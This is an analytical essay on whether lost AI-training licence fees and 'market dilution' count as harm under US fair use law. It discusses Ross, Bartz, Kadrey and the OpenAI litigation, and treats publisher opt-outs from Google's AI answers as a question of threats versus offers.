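Texaco's scientists read the articles for the same purpose as any subscriber. When a use has a new purpose, judges have mostly refused to count the lost licence fee as harm. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court reasoned that authors rarely license mockery of their own work, so there is no market in such licences for copyright to protect.

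That reasoning depends on the absence of a market. Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley (2006) was a harder test because the owner already earned money by licensing its images to others. A publisher had sought a licence for seven concert images but couldn't agree on a price with the owner. It reproduced them anyway, at reduced size, in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. The Second Circuit found the use fair and held that the owner could not claim fees for a transformative use as a loss. It added that a publisher's willingness to pay doesn't prove that it needed permission. In a 2014 case about a searchable database of library books, the same court said that a missing licence fee counts as harm only when the use substitutes for the original.

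The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reached a similar result in Tresona Multimedia v. Burbank High School (2020), a dispute over songs performed by a school show choir. The Illusion of More's *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*, a blog post sympathetic to authors, quotes the central passage. The judges wrote that the owner loses a potential market in every fair use case if that market is defined as "the theoretical market for licensing" the disputed use. They added that owners can't keep others out of fair use markets merely by starting to sell licences for parody, news reporting, education or other transformative uses.

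A copyright owner can still have a claim to a licence fee when someone uses the work for a new purpose. TVEyes let clients search television broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. In 2018 the Second Circuit called the service somewhat transformative but still counted Fox News's lost licence fees as harm, because clients were watching Fox's own programmes.

### How unnecessary licences become expected ones

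The law professor James Gibson explained in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007) how a licensing market can grow even where the law doesn't require a licence. For example, a documentary maker might want to show a painting in the background of a scene. She thinks the use is probably fair, but the test is vague, a lawsuit could delay her film, and a court can award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. So she buys a licence. Other film-makers do the same, some because insurers or distributors insist. When one refuses and goes to court, the painter can show that film-makers customarily pay. The judge counts the unpaid fee as a loss to the painter and rules against the film-maker, which gives the next one more reason to pay.

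A little arithmetic shows how strong the pressure can be. Let p be the probability that a court would find the use fair. If a licence costs $5,000 and losing would cost $150,000, someone who cares only about the average result should buy the licence whenever

(1 − p) × 150,000 > 5,000

A film-maker should therefore pay for a licence unless she is about 97% sure she would win in court, and she should be even surer if she would have to pay her own legal costs. Almost every film-maker might buy licences while believing they were unnecessary.

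Gibson called this doctrinal feedback, and it is feedback in the sense used in the first section. Treating the payments as evidence that painters were entitled to them would therefore be an error. The Bill Graham decision protects against that error only if judges apply it.

Feedback can also keep a licensing market from forming. A company that expects a licence to count against it in court may refuse to buy any. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in March 2025 that a director of engineering at Meta had warned colleagues that if they licensed a single book, the company could no longer rely on a fair use strategy. If firms stay out of the market for that reason, a lack of deals is no better evidence of whether copyright holders are entitled to fees than a large number of deals would be.

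### Ross and the market nobody had tested

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a rival search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million public opinions and did not generate text of its own. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, using thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions in them. Each question came with several passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant, and those labelled great were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

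In 2023, the trial judge, Bibas, decided to leave fair use to a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*). He found harm to two markets, legal research services and data for training AI. Thomson Reuters didn't have to be selling training data because, he wrote, "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025). According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), part of the reason was that Ross had not produced enough evidence that there was no such potential market. The fourth fair use factor carried substantial weight in the ruling, according to Sag (2025) in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*.

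This goes further than Texaco, where the publishers could point to licences that companies were buying, because Ross had to disprove a market that nobody had tested. Defendants normally have to prove fair use, so the copyright owner wins the point when there is no evidence either way, and one can imagine a potential market for almost any use. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that the judges on appeal questioned whether the burden of proof should drive the analysis at all.

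Thomson Reuters argued that a market existed because Ross had paid a third party for memos after being refused a licence. Ross replied that nobody traded in individual headnotes and that it was the only company to have used headnotes for AI. The payment shows that Ross valued the memos, but it is poor evidence of what the headnotes were worth, because much of the money must have paid for the contractors' work.

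If Thomson Reuters would not license its headnotes to a competitor, then without the copying Ross would have written its questions from the public opinions or given up. Thomson Reuters would have received no fee in either case, so on the counterfactual comparative account it lost no fees from Ross. One can still say that Ross should have paid for what it took, but that is a moralised baseline, and the fee is then whatever a court thinks reasonable. The claim to lost subscribers doesn't have this problem. MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* reports that at the hearing the company's lawyer claimed the loss of both subscribers and potential licensing revenue.

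### Bartz, Kadrey and the appeal

Two federal judges in San Francisco reached the opposite conclusion about training fees in June 2025, two days apart. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the company that makes the AI model Claude. Judge William Alsup held that training on their books was highly transformative and a fair use. He accepted that a market in training licences might develop, but said such a market was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

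In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against thirteen authors and gave a fuller reason for excluding lost licence fees. If judges counted the fees for a transformative use, he wrote, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case. He excluded them even though Meta had discussed spending as much as $100 million on book licences. But he thought that AI companies would often lose such cases because machine-written books can crowd out human ones, a loss the next section examines, and that companies which needed books would find a way to pay for them. Authors might then receive licence fees because they had won cases that didn't rely on lost fees.

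On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed the judgment for Thomson Reuters against Ross, in the first ruling by a US appeals court on training AI with copyrighted material. Ross had argued that its users never saw a headnote. The court considered the product rather than just the training, and found that both companies used the headnotes to help people research the law. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's description of Ross's use as "minimally transformative at best". Ross also didn't need the headnotes, since it could have drawn its questions from the opinions. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court's response that "ease is not a justification for copying."

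Brinsa reports that Thomson Reuters won on the fourth factor because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's market. Ross advertised its service against Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. That reason holds even if there is no market for training data. An appeals court can affirm a judgment without adopting every reason the trial judge gave, so the result alone doesn't make Bibas's reasoning about a potential market for training data appellate law.

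A later brief also provides slight, indirect evidence that the ruling gave owners little support on this point. After the decision, the Copyright Alliance, a trade group for copyright owners, filed a brief in the pending New York litigation against OpenAI. The group cites the Third Circuit when discussing transformative purpose, but not when arguing that lost training licences count as harm.

| Ruling | Copied material and use | Purpose | Do lost training fees count? | Outcome |
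|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross, trial court, February 2025 | Headnotes, to train a competing search engine | Not transformative | Yes, even if the market is only potential | Not fair |
| Bartz, June 2025 | Books, to train a language model | Highly transformative | No | Training fair, pirated library not fair |
| Kadrey, June 2025 | Books, to train a language model | Highly transformative | No | Fair on the evidence presented |
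| Ross, appeal, September 2026 | Headnotes, to train a competing search engine | Minimally transformative at best | Harm found because Ross was a substitute for Westlaw | Not fair |

The trial judges' answers about fees follow their answers about purpose. The cases also differ in their facts. Before the appeal, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) noted that Ross's system wasn't generative, that the legal summaries it used had relatively little creativity, and that it competed more directly with the owner than the systems in other cases did. The appeal judges stressed that they weren't deciding a case about generative AI. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in pending suits almost immediately.

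Measuring the harm from substitution also requires a careful baseline. If 100 law firms moved from Westlaw to Ross, and 70 would have moved even if Ross's contractors had written every question themselves, Thomson Reuters lost 30 customers because of the copying. It lost the other 70 to lawful competition, just as the schoolmasters lost out to a rival who undercut their fees. The figure of 30 assumes that Thomson Reuters owns its headnotes. But the case for that ownership rests on the editors' creative choices and the value of encouraging such work, so it doesn't depend on any claim of harm.

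### What the Bartz settlement leaves open

Alsup ruled partly against Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. He held that fair use did not cover keeping them as a permanent library. In September 2025, with a trial on that claim approaching, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works.

The $3,000 per book is better understood as the price of avoiding the trial than as the price of training on a book. The law ordinarily sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so damages for 480,000 works could range from $360 million to $72 billion. The ordinary loss from one pirated copy is a single sale, perhaps $20, and Alsup had already held that authors had no claim to a fee for the training.

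The agreement settled past claims and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. By ending the case, it kept an appeals court from reviewing what Alsup had said about training fees. If other companies now budget $3,000 a book because Anthropic paid it, their payments will be an example of the feedback Gibson described, and weak evidence of what authors were owed.

### Real deals and the threat of a lawsuit

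Owners can reply to Alsup and Chhabria that the circularity objection applies only to potential markets, and so no longer holds once people are buying and selling training licences. Keith Kupferschmid, who heads the Copyright Alliance, makes this argument in a passage quoted by The Illusion of More. The Copyright Alliance's brief cites OpenAI's agreement with the publisher Axel Springer, Amazon's with the *New York Times*, and others between several record companies and AI firms. In the Ross appeal, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity supported Thomson Reuters and also argued that there was an established market. Authors Alliance (2025), which represents writers, disagrees with the owners and filed a brief for Ross.

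Existing deals show that a market for training licences exists, but not that copyright holders had a right to charge for training. Suppose a landowner charges walkers a dollar to use a path that may be a public right of way, and ninety out of a hundred pay to avoid an argument. The landowner has a real and profitable market, but if the path is public, the ten who didn't pay owed him nothing. The number of people who paid doesn't show whether the path is public.

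The US Copyright Office took a position closer to the owners' in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on generative AI training. It said that where licences are available to meet AI developers' needs, unlicensed training will count against fair use under the fourth factor. It also said that if the barriers to licensing some kinds of work can't be overcome, there will be no functioning market to harm, and the factor may favour the developer. The report doesn't bind courts. It applies Texaco's approach to each kind of work separately, so a record company with a licensing department would have a stronger case than a blogger who can't be traced, although developers copied their works in the same way.

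That difference makes sense on one theory of fair use. The legal scholar Wendy Gordon argued in 1982 that the defence exists largely for cases where people can't reach a deal that would benefit them both. If so, a working market in licences is relevant because it shows that bargaining is possible, which can be established without assuming that anyone has a right to a fee. This is a better argument than Kupferschmid's. But agreements with large publishers and record companies don't prove that a developer could bargain with millions of separate authors. And easy bargaining, as the novelist's case showed, doesn't determine who should own the right at the start.

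Critics reply that developers pay because they fear lawsuits. The timing gives this claim some support. Programmers sued in late 2022, artists in early 2023 and authors in mid-2023, and the agreements cited in the brief came later. Some deals are part of a settlement. Universal Music announced a licensing agreement with the AI music company Udio in October 2025 when it ended its lawsuit against the company.

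The threat of a lawsuit can get the novelist a price close to what she would receive if the law were plainly on her side. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a court will find the training unfair, in which case the firm would owe her 100. The firm should pay up to 5 to remove that risk. With a clear right to refuse consent, she would have received 6. An observer who saw a payment of 5 might take it for a healthy market price, even though the training was 95% likely to be lawful without any payment.

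Fear of litigation doesn't explain every deal, because developers also buy clean files, unpublished archives, fresh news and permission to show readers parts of an article. OpenAI's agreement with Axel Springer let ChatGPT display summaries of its publications' stories. Suppose that of every $10 a developer pays a newspaper, $4 is for well-organised files, $3 for display and $2 for dropping old claims. Only $1 is then for permission to train. The developer would pay the $4 for files even if everyone agreed that training was fair use, so that payment isn't evidence about whether it is.

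Owners can cite some deals that look more like a pure training licence. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on certain non-fiction titles for three years. The books were already on sale, so the company could have bought and scanned copies cheaply, though the publisher could supply better files. But the price still includes the buyer's guess about how judges will rule. A better test would be what developers pay in a country such as Singapore, whose 2021 copyright law lets companies copy works for computational analysis if they have lawful access. Payments there would roughly measure the value of access and convenience, and whatever developers paid above that in America would mostly be for avoiding legal risk.

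### Whether "not entitled" assumes fair use

Copyright owners can also accuse Judge Alsup of circular reasoning. If he denied that authors were entitled to training fees because training is fair use, he assumed his conclusion. His ruling is sound if he denied it because the purpose was transformative, since that finding doesn't depend on lost fees. A judge can decide from the facts of the use whether its purpose is new, exclude lost fees for uses of that kind, look for other harm to the market, and only then weigh the fair use factors together.

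This makes purpose an independent ground only if the judge's reason for finding the purpose new wasn't that the use seemed harmless to the owner. The Supreme Court made it harder to separate purpose from harm to the owner in Warhol v. Goldsmith (2023). The Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed a magazine an image of the musician Prince based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. The Court found that the image and the photograph served substantially the same purpose, since both were portraits of Prince for magazine stories about him. It also treated the risk that one would replace the other as part of the inquiry into purpose. A judge who follows Warhol may therefore be considering the market before reaching the fourth factor.

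The result also depends on how one describes the purpose. Novelists write to entertain readers, and a developer copies novels to train a language model, so the purposes look different. But if people use the finished model to produce stories, both the novels and the model supply entertaining prose. The Illusion of More makes this objection to Chhabria, who held that Meta's purpose was different but worried that its product would compete with authors. His two views are consistent, because something made for a new purpose can still take customers from something older, so a difference in purpose is weak evidence that two products don't compete.

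In Ross, the appeals judges described the purpose by looking at the finished product. That was easy because the search engine did only one job, the same one as Westlaw. A general chatbot writes stories, but it also writes computer code, answers medical questions and drafts wedding speeches, so looking at the finished product doesn't identify a single purpose. A judge needs some further reason to choose one of those uses over the others.

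The Copyright Act doesn't supply a baseline for measuring harm. Copyright owners can argue that the Act gives them the exclusive right to make copies, so a developer that wants an exception should justify it. But the section that grants this right makes it "subject to" the section on fair use, which provides that a fair use is not an infringement. Because Congress limited the right in this way, owners can't treat a world without unlicensed copying as the natural starting point.

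A more promising ground is copyright's own rationale, that paying authors leads to more and better books. A non-fiction writer who expects to earn $20,000 from a book would gain 12.5% from a $2,500 training licence, and some writers might finish books they would otherwise abandon. A fee of $20 would probably change nothing. One would have to weigh the gain against whatever the public loses if developers train on fewer books. This comparison doesn't assume that authors have a right to a fee, and it could favour either side, though it applies mainly to books not yet written. Neither Alsup nor Chhabria tried to estimate how much training fees would affect what people write.

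The next important ruling on these fees may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined cases against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance quotes the defendants as arguing that "fair use applies for all the same reasons" as in earlier decisions. The Alliance replies that training isn't transformative and that, even if it were, that alone wouldn't decide the case. To show that lost training licences count, its brief cites a 1996 ruling against a shop that sold photocopied university course packs, a 1998 ruling against a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld*, and Texaco. The judges in all three cases found little or nothing transformative about the copying.

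Those precedents will therefore help the owners mainly if Stein first decides that training has no new purpose. If he decides it has one, the Second Circuit's rulings on the concert posters and the library database suggest that he should not count the licence fees as harm. The owners would then need evidence of another kind of loss, such as readers who get a newspaper's reporting from ChatGPT and stop paying for the newspaper.

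## Machine-written books that compete with human authors

Judge Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees as harm in Kadrey v. Meta, but he thought the thirteen authors had neglected a better argument. People can use a language model to write novels, biographies and gardening guides very quickly, and sell them in competition with the books it was trained on. Even if the new books don't copy a sentence from the old ones, some readers will buy them instead. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) calls this market dilution.

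The US Copyright Office had endorsed the idea a month earlier in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, while admitting that it was "uncharted territory". The Office reasoned that the fourth fair use factor covers any "effect" on the market for a work. If thousands of machine-written romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human ones. Machine-made songs can also shrink musicians' royalties even if nobody stops listening to the musicians. Suppose a streaming service divides $1,000 a month according to plays. A singer with 10 of the month's 1,000 plays earns $10. If machine-made songs add another 1,000 plays but no revenue, her 10 plays earn her only $5.

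Dilution differs from sales lost to copies, which judges have always counted as harm. If Meta's language model, Llama, printed out a novel on request, people could read the author's words without paying her. But Meta had trained Llama not to do this, and neither side's expert could get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. With dilution, the author loses a sale to a different book, and she would have no claim against that book if a person had written it.

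Chhabria expected some authors to suffer more than others. He doubted that machine-written books would hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but thought they might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. He considered news articles and books on garden care more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

### Why the authors lost

The authors didn't mention dilution in their complaint or in their own request for judgment, and relied on a short passage in which an expert described reports of AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books, at least in the short term. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but Chhabria held that the authors needed some evidence to counter this finding. If they had offered any that a jury could have used, he would have let the issue go to trial.

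He wanted to know whether Llama in particular could write such books, whether they would compete with, say, Sarah Silverman's memoir, and how many sales they would take, now and as models improve. He also raised the question of the baseline by asking how the threat to the authors' sales would differ if developers could not copy their books.

### What the author would have sold

Suppose a novelist would sell 1,000 copies of her book if there were no language models. She would sell 702 if developers trained their models on other people's books but not hers, and she sells 700 now that they have included hers. If developers had used no copyrighted books without permission and had relied on older books in the public domain instead, their models would write worse novels, and she might sell 850.

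| Baseline | Copies sold in the baseline | Copies sold now | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language models | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Models trained on no unlicensed books | 850 | 700 | 150 |
| Models trained on other authors' books but not hers | 702 | 700 | 2 |

Chhabria used the baseline of 850. He wrote that "the proper comparison isn't to a world with no LLMs" (large language models), but to one in which developers hadn't trained them on copyrighted books. A model trained only on public-domain books might also flood the market, and the copying doesn't cause that part of the loss. He thought the copying still mattered, because there was plenty of evidence that training on books makes models more creative and better at writing long texts.

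He wasn't entirely consistent, though. When he listed the missing evidence, he asked about a world where developers can't copy "those books", meaning the plaintiffs' own. Read literally, that is the baseline of 702. Under it, thirteen authors could probably never show much of a loss, because their books are a tiny part of a model's training data.

Another problem with the baseline of 850 is that it assumes developers would have done without the books, whereas Chhabria expected them to pay for permission if they needed it. Their models would then be about as good as they are now, and the novelist would still sell about 700 copies. Her only loss from unlicensed training would be the missing fee, which Chhabria had excluded as circular, and not the 150 sales. One reason to use the baseline anyway is that the fourth factor concerns the effect of the use, and the use is the copying, whether or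 not anyone pays for it.

Licence fees might not make up for dilution. If the novelist earns $3 a copy, losing 150 sales costs her $450. But once other authors have agreed to license their books, refusing would save her only two sales, or $6, so she would do better to accept $7. Every other author is in the same position, so a developer that bargained with them one at a time could get all their books for $7 each. They would have to bargain together to recover the $450 each.

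### From one copier to all of them

In Campbell, the rap parody case, the Supreme Court said that judges must consider both the harm one defendant caused and whether "unrestricted and widespread conduct of the sort engaged in by the defendant" would substantially harm the market for the original. For example, if one library's photocopying costs a journal one subscription, the same copying by 500 libraries costs it 500.

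Under this test, a developer can't excuse itself by saying that its rivals would have trained on the same books, because the baseline is a world in which none of them did. The ten employers who automated together could use that defence, but it fails in copyright cases.

But a judge still has to decide what counts as conduct "of the sort". If it means training on this novelist's book, every developer in the baseline omits only her book, and she sells about 702 copies. If it means training on any copyrighted book without permission, no developer in the baseline does so, and she sells 850. This problem doesn't arise when libraries photocopy a journal, because they are all copying the same thing.

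Chhabria seems to have had the broader description in mind. It also fits what Meta did, since the company downloaded whole libraries of pirated books without selecting particular novels. On the narrower description, a developer could tell each author that her book made almost no difference, even though the books together reduced each author's sales by 150. This is a reason to add up the effects of all the copying, and it doesn't assume that any of it was wrongful.

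OpenAI (2026), in its brief in the New York litigation, argues that because its own training did no significant harm to authors, similar training by others wouldn't either. That doesn't follow, because losses too small to matter one at a time can add up, as they do with the 500 libraries.

A better objection is that copyright belongs to individual authors, while dilution is mostly a collective effect. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither side in the OpenAI case, Sag (2026) argues that individual rights are a poor fit for such "speculative collective harms". He accepts, though, that some indirect substitution may count in appropriate circumstances. The novelist's copyright covers only her own book, and she lost two sales because of the use of that book. She lost the other 148 because developers copied other people's books. A class action could join all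 the owners, but each would still be claiming mostly for the effects of copying someone else's work.

### The reply that this is ordinary competition

Judge Alsup had already rejected the theory in Bartz. He assumed for the sake of argument that training would lead to an explosion of competing books. In his view, the authors might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well", which would also produce more competitors. He held that the Copyright Act exists to promote original works and doesn't protect authors from competition.

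This applies to books the principle on which the Gloucester schoolmasters lost their case. OpenAI adds a reason specific to copyright, which is that an author owns her manner of expression but not her ideas, facts or genre. It cites the Google Books case, in which the Second Circuit considered readers who don't buy a book because they found the historical fact they needed in a search result. The court didn't count those lost sales, because nobody owns facts. By the same reasoning, a novelist has no more claim against a machine-written romance than against one by a person who grew up reading her novels. That argument rests on the limits of what authors own, and people can defend those limits without saying anything about harm.

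Another of OpenAI's arguments is circular. OpenAI quotes the Second Circuit's 2014 ruling on the library database, which held that economic harm from transformative uses doesn't count because such uses "by definition" don't substitute for the original. Under that definition, a judge has to know whether training leads to substitutes before she can call it transformative, so she can't use the label to show that it doesn't.

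Groups that favour broad fair use have made similar arguments about competition. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes an example from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The foundation argues that if readers choose AI-assisted romances over Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels, copyright law gives her no right to keep the new books off the market. Authors Alliance, for which Kang writes, warned in its own brief that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it".

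Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* accused Chhabria of departing from Campbell, where the Supreme Court said that market substitution is the only harm that counts. Chhabria's answer was that someone who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human one has substituted one for the other, whereas a parody that puts people off a song doesn't replace it. The group also objected that almost any competing work would count as harmful under his theory. He had already answered that a single similar book would rarely take enough sales to matter, while a language model can produce millions. Because this makes harm a matter of degree, the group may still be right that copyright owners would use the theory against later technologies.

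The theory is also new. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a post on the law professor Edward Lee's blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, points out that Chhabria's remarks about dilution were dicta, meaning they weren't needed to decide the case and don't bind other judges. Lee's earlier post, *US Copyright issues pre-publication version of 3rd report on AI training* (2025), described the Copyright Office's version as new and untested. That gives other judges good reason to examine the theory carefully, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong. Chhabria thought dilution had never mattered before because no earlier technology could produce so many competing works.

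### A competitor built from copies

Publishers and creative unions reply that a language model isn't an ordinary competitor, because its developer built it by copying the books it now competes with. The Association of American Publishers, in a brief that Kang quotes, describes a flood of books and other texts "built on the backs of their own works". The Writers Guild of America made the same complaint to the Copyright Office about AI-generated scripts. The Office rejected the comparison with human learning, partly because a student who wants to learn from books has to buy or borrow them, and can't copy every book in a library for free.

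The copying is a fact about how developers made the model, so citing it doesn't assume that it was wrongful. It also helps to identify the loss, by explaining why the novelist should claim for 150 sales and not for 300. But it doesn't show that a judge should count those 150 sales against the developer. A writer who learned her craft from library books also takes sales from the authors she read, and nobody counts those sales against her.

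If the difference is that developers didn't have permission, the argument assumes that they needed it, which is what a judge in a fair use case has to decide. When the authors argued that Meta's downloads were piracy and so couldn't be fair use, Chhabria said that the argument "begs the question".

If a baker uses a rival's oven every night without asking, the rival can blame him for the sales she loses to his bread. Nothing is wrong with the bread itself, but everyone agrees that the oven is hers. Human authors can't rely on that kind of agreement, because the dispute is about whether their rights cover AI training at all.

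Chhabria came close to the same mistake when he said that competition from Llama's books wouldn't be "legitimate". He was contrasting Llama with earlier cases in which video game companies had copied a console maker's code to learn how the console worked. He reasoned that those companies didn't benefit from the creative expression in the code, whereas a language model writes better because of the creative expression in its training books. That difference is real, but it doesn't distinguish a model from a human novelist, who also writes better because of what she has read.

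Scale does distinguish training a model from teaching a person to write. Chhabria thought that teaching children to write was "not remotely like" building a product with which one person can generate countless books. The Copyright Office quotes the law professor Robert Brauneis, who argues that training a model "transcends the human limitations that underlie the structure of the exclusive rights". It was safe to let people learn from books for free as long as no reader could turn a library into thousands of rival novels. This argument doesn't depend on any wrongdoing by developers. But because it is based on how much a model can write, it applies equally to the 150 sales that the novelist would lose to models trained only on public-domain books.

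Chhabria counted dilution as harm mainly because it weakens the incentive to write. A novelist who expects to sell 700 copies instead of 850 may write fewer books or give up. Dilution has an advantage over lost licence fees as a theory of harm, because whether the novelist was owed a fee depends on whether training is fair use, but she sells 700 copies however a judge later rules.

The incentive argument needs evidence that lower sales lead to fewer or worse books, a link Chhabria inferred but didn't measure. It also depends on what copyright is for. If readers enjoy machine-written novels as much as human ones, the public could end up with more good books even as novelists give up. Chhabria wrote that copyright law is above all about the incentive for "human beings" to create. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), in a brief in the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic, argues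 that the law's purpose isn't limited to encouraging human authorship, and that generative AI helps people express themselves. Neither position is circular, but a judge who counts the novelist's 150 lost sales because they discourage human writing has to defend the claim that human writing has special value.

### Dilution in the OpenAI litigation

In September 2026, the parties in the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Stein to decide without a trial whether training is fair use. He accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Kang counts 29 for the authors and publishers, 19 for the companies and 8 for neither side. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that filed a brief for the companies, counts at least 44 that address dilution. Only the market for training licences drew more comment.

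The federal government also supports OpenAI. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training is fair use, and that if developers had to pay for licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford to compete. Sag, who agrees with the Department, reports that it also rejects dilution and dismisses Chhabria's discussion as dicta written without briefing.

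By early December 2026, Stein had apparently not ruled. He doesn't have to follow Chhabria, and OpenAI argues that the theory is wrong under the Second Circuit's precedents, which bind him. If he accepts the theory, what the sales evidence shows will depend on the baseline he chooses. OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, compared sales trends for more than 100 of the authors' books with those for books that OpenAI had not used in training, and found no statistically significant difference.

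Leonard's comparison is like the one between the novelist's 702 and 700. If machine-written books had cut the sales of both groups by 30%, he would still have found no difference between them. He also looked at the authors' sales before and after OpenAI released its products and found no systematic decline in the trend. This second result is better evidence against a large loss so far, although growth in the book market for other reasons could hide one. Many of these authors are famous, and Chhabria had expected famous authors to lose the least.

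## Consent to the use of data when refusing has a cost

Authors and AI firms could avoid arguing about lost sales if the firms asked for permission first. Someone who freely agrees to a use of her work can't normally claim it wronged her, even if she earns less as a result. But her agreement may not count if she gave it under a threat, and a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than they would be under some baseline. Deciding whether she consented freely therefore raises the same problem of choosing a baseline as deciding whether the use harmed her.

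Publishers have faced this problem since 2024, when Google began placing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results. Google bases the answers partly on pages it collects for search. A publisher that blocked Google's crawler, the program that collects the pages, would drop out of search. It could instead add a tag that kept its text out of the answers, but the tag also removed the preview text from its ordinary search results, so the publisher would probably lose readers.

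### What the competition authorities have done

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in October 2025 that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator write rules specifically for Google. It imposed the first such rule, the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), on 3 June 2026. The rule requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI answers and from AI training, and forbids Google from ranking them lower in ordinary results for doing so. Google doesn't have to remove pages it has already used in training, and it may still obtain withheld pages from open-source datasets. The CMA gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to let publishers choose page by page, according to its summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

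Google released an opt-out worldwide on 31 August, but it is a single switch for all the AI features in search. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* that publishers could see how often their pages appeared in AI answers but not how many readers clicked through. Google had to give British publishers the click figures by 3 December. In the meantime, Chris Dicker, whose company owns the website Trusted Reviews, said that "everyone is holding off".

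The European Commission has been investigating Google's AI Overviews since December 2025. It sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out control (The News International, 2026, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*). In July 2026 it fined Google over other search practices, but that decision doesn't cover AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*). In August a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for the AI answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Five French publisher groups then sent the Commission evidence from the July launch of AI Overviews in France (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). By early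 December the Commission had apparently announced no decision on AI Overviews.

### Threats, offers and a right to be listed

Most philosophers who discuss threats start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Kiener explains in *Coercion* that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Nozick used two baselines for "worse" and "better": what people would normally expect to happen, and what morality requires. A robber who says "your money or your life" makes a threat on either baseline, because people normally expect to keep both and are entitled to both.

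In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. In another of Nozick's cases, a drug supplier who usually charges an addict $20 a dose now demands an unpleasant task as well. Nozick thought this was a threat because the addict expected to pay only $20, even though morality may require the supplier to sell no drugs at all. His rule was to use the baseline that the recipient prefers when the two differ.

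Suppose a publisher earned $100,000 a year from search visitors before AI answers appeared. It now earns $70,000 if it lets Google use its pages in the answers and $20,000 if it leaves Google's results. It would earn $65,000 if it could stay in the ordinary results while keeping its pages out of the answers, because many readers would be content with answers drawn from other sites. Under Google's old terms, the publisher could in effect choose only between earning $70,000 and earning $20,000.

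| Baseline | Income in the baseline | Change if the publisher refuses | Threat or offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected when AI answers began | 100 | −80 | Threat |
| Expected by refusers after two years of the old terms | 20 | 0 | Offer |
| Required, if there is a right to be listed without feeding AI | 65 | −45 | Threat |
| Required, if there is no right to be listed | 20 | 0 | Offer |

When Google's AI answers began, publishers expected search to go on as before. *The Tiger Awakes*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the old arrangement as a rough exchange in which publishers allowed crawling because Google sent them readers. Google then added a condition, much as the drug supplier did: to keep their place in search, publishers had to let the answers use their content. After two years, publishers expect to lose that place if they refuse, so the same proposal now looks like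 an offer rather than a threat, merely because Google has kept making it.

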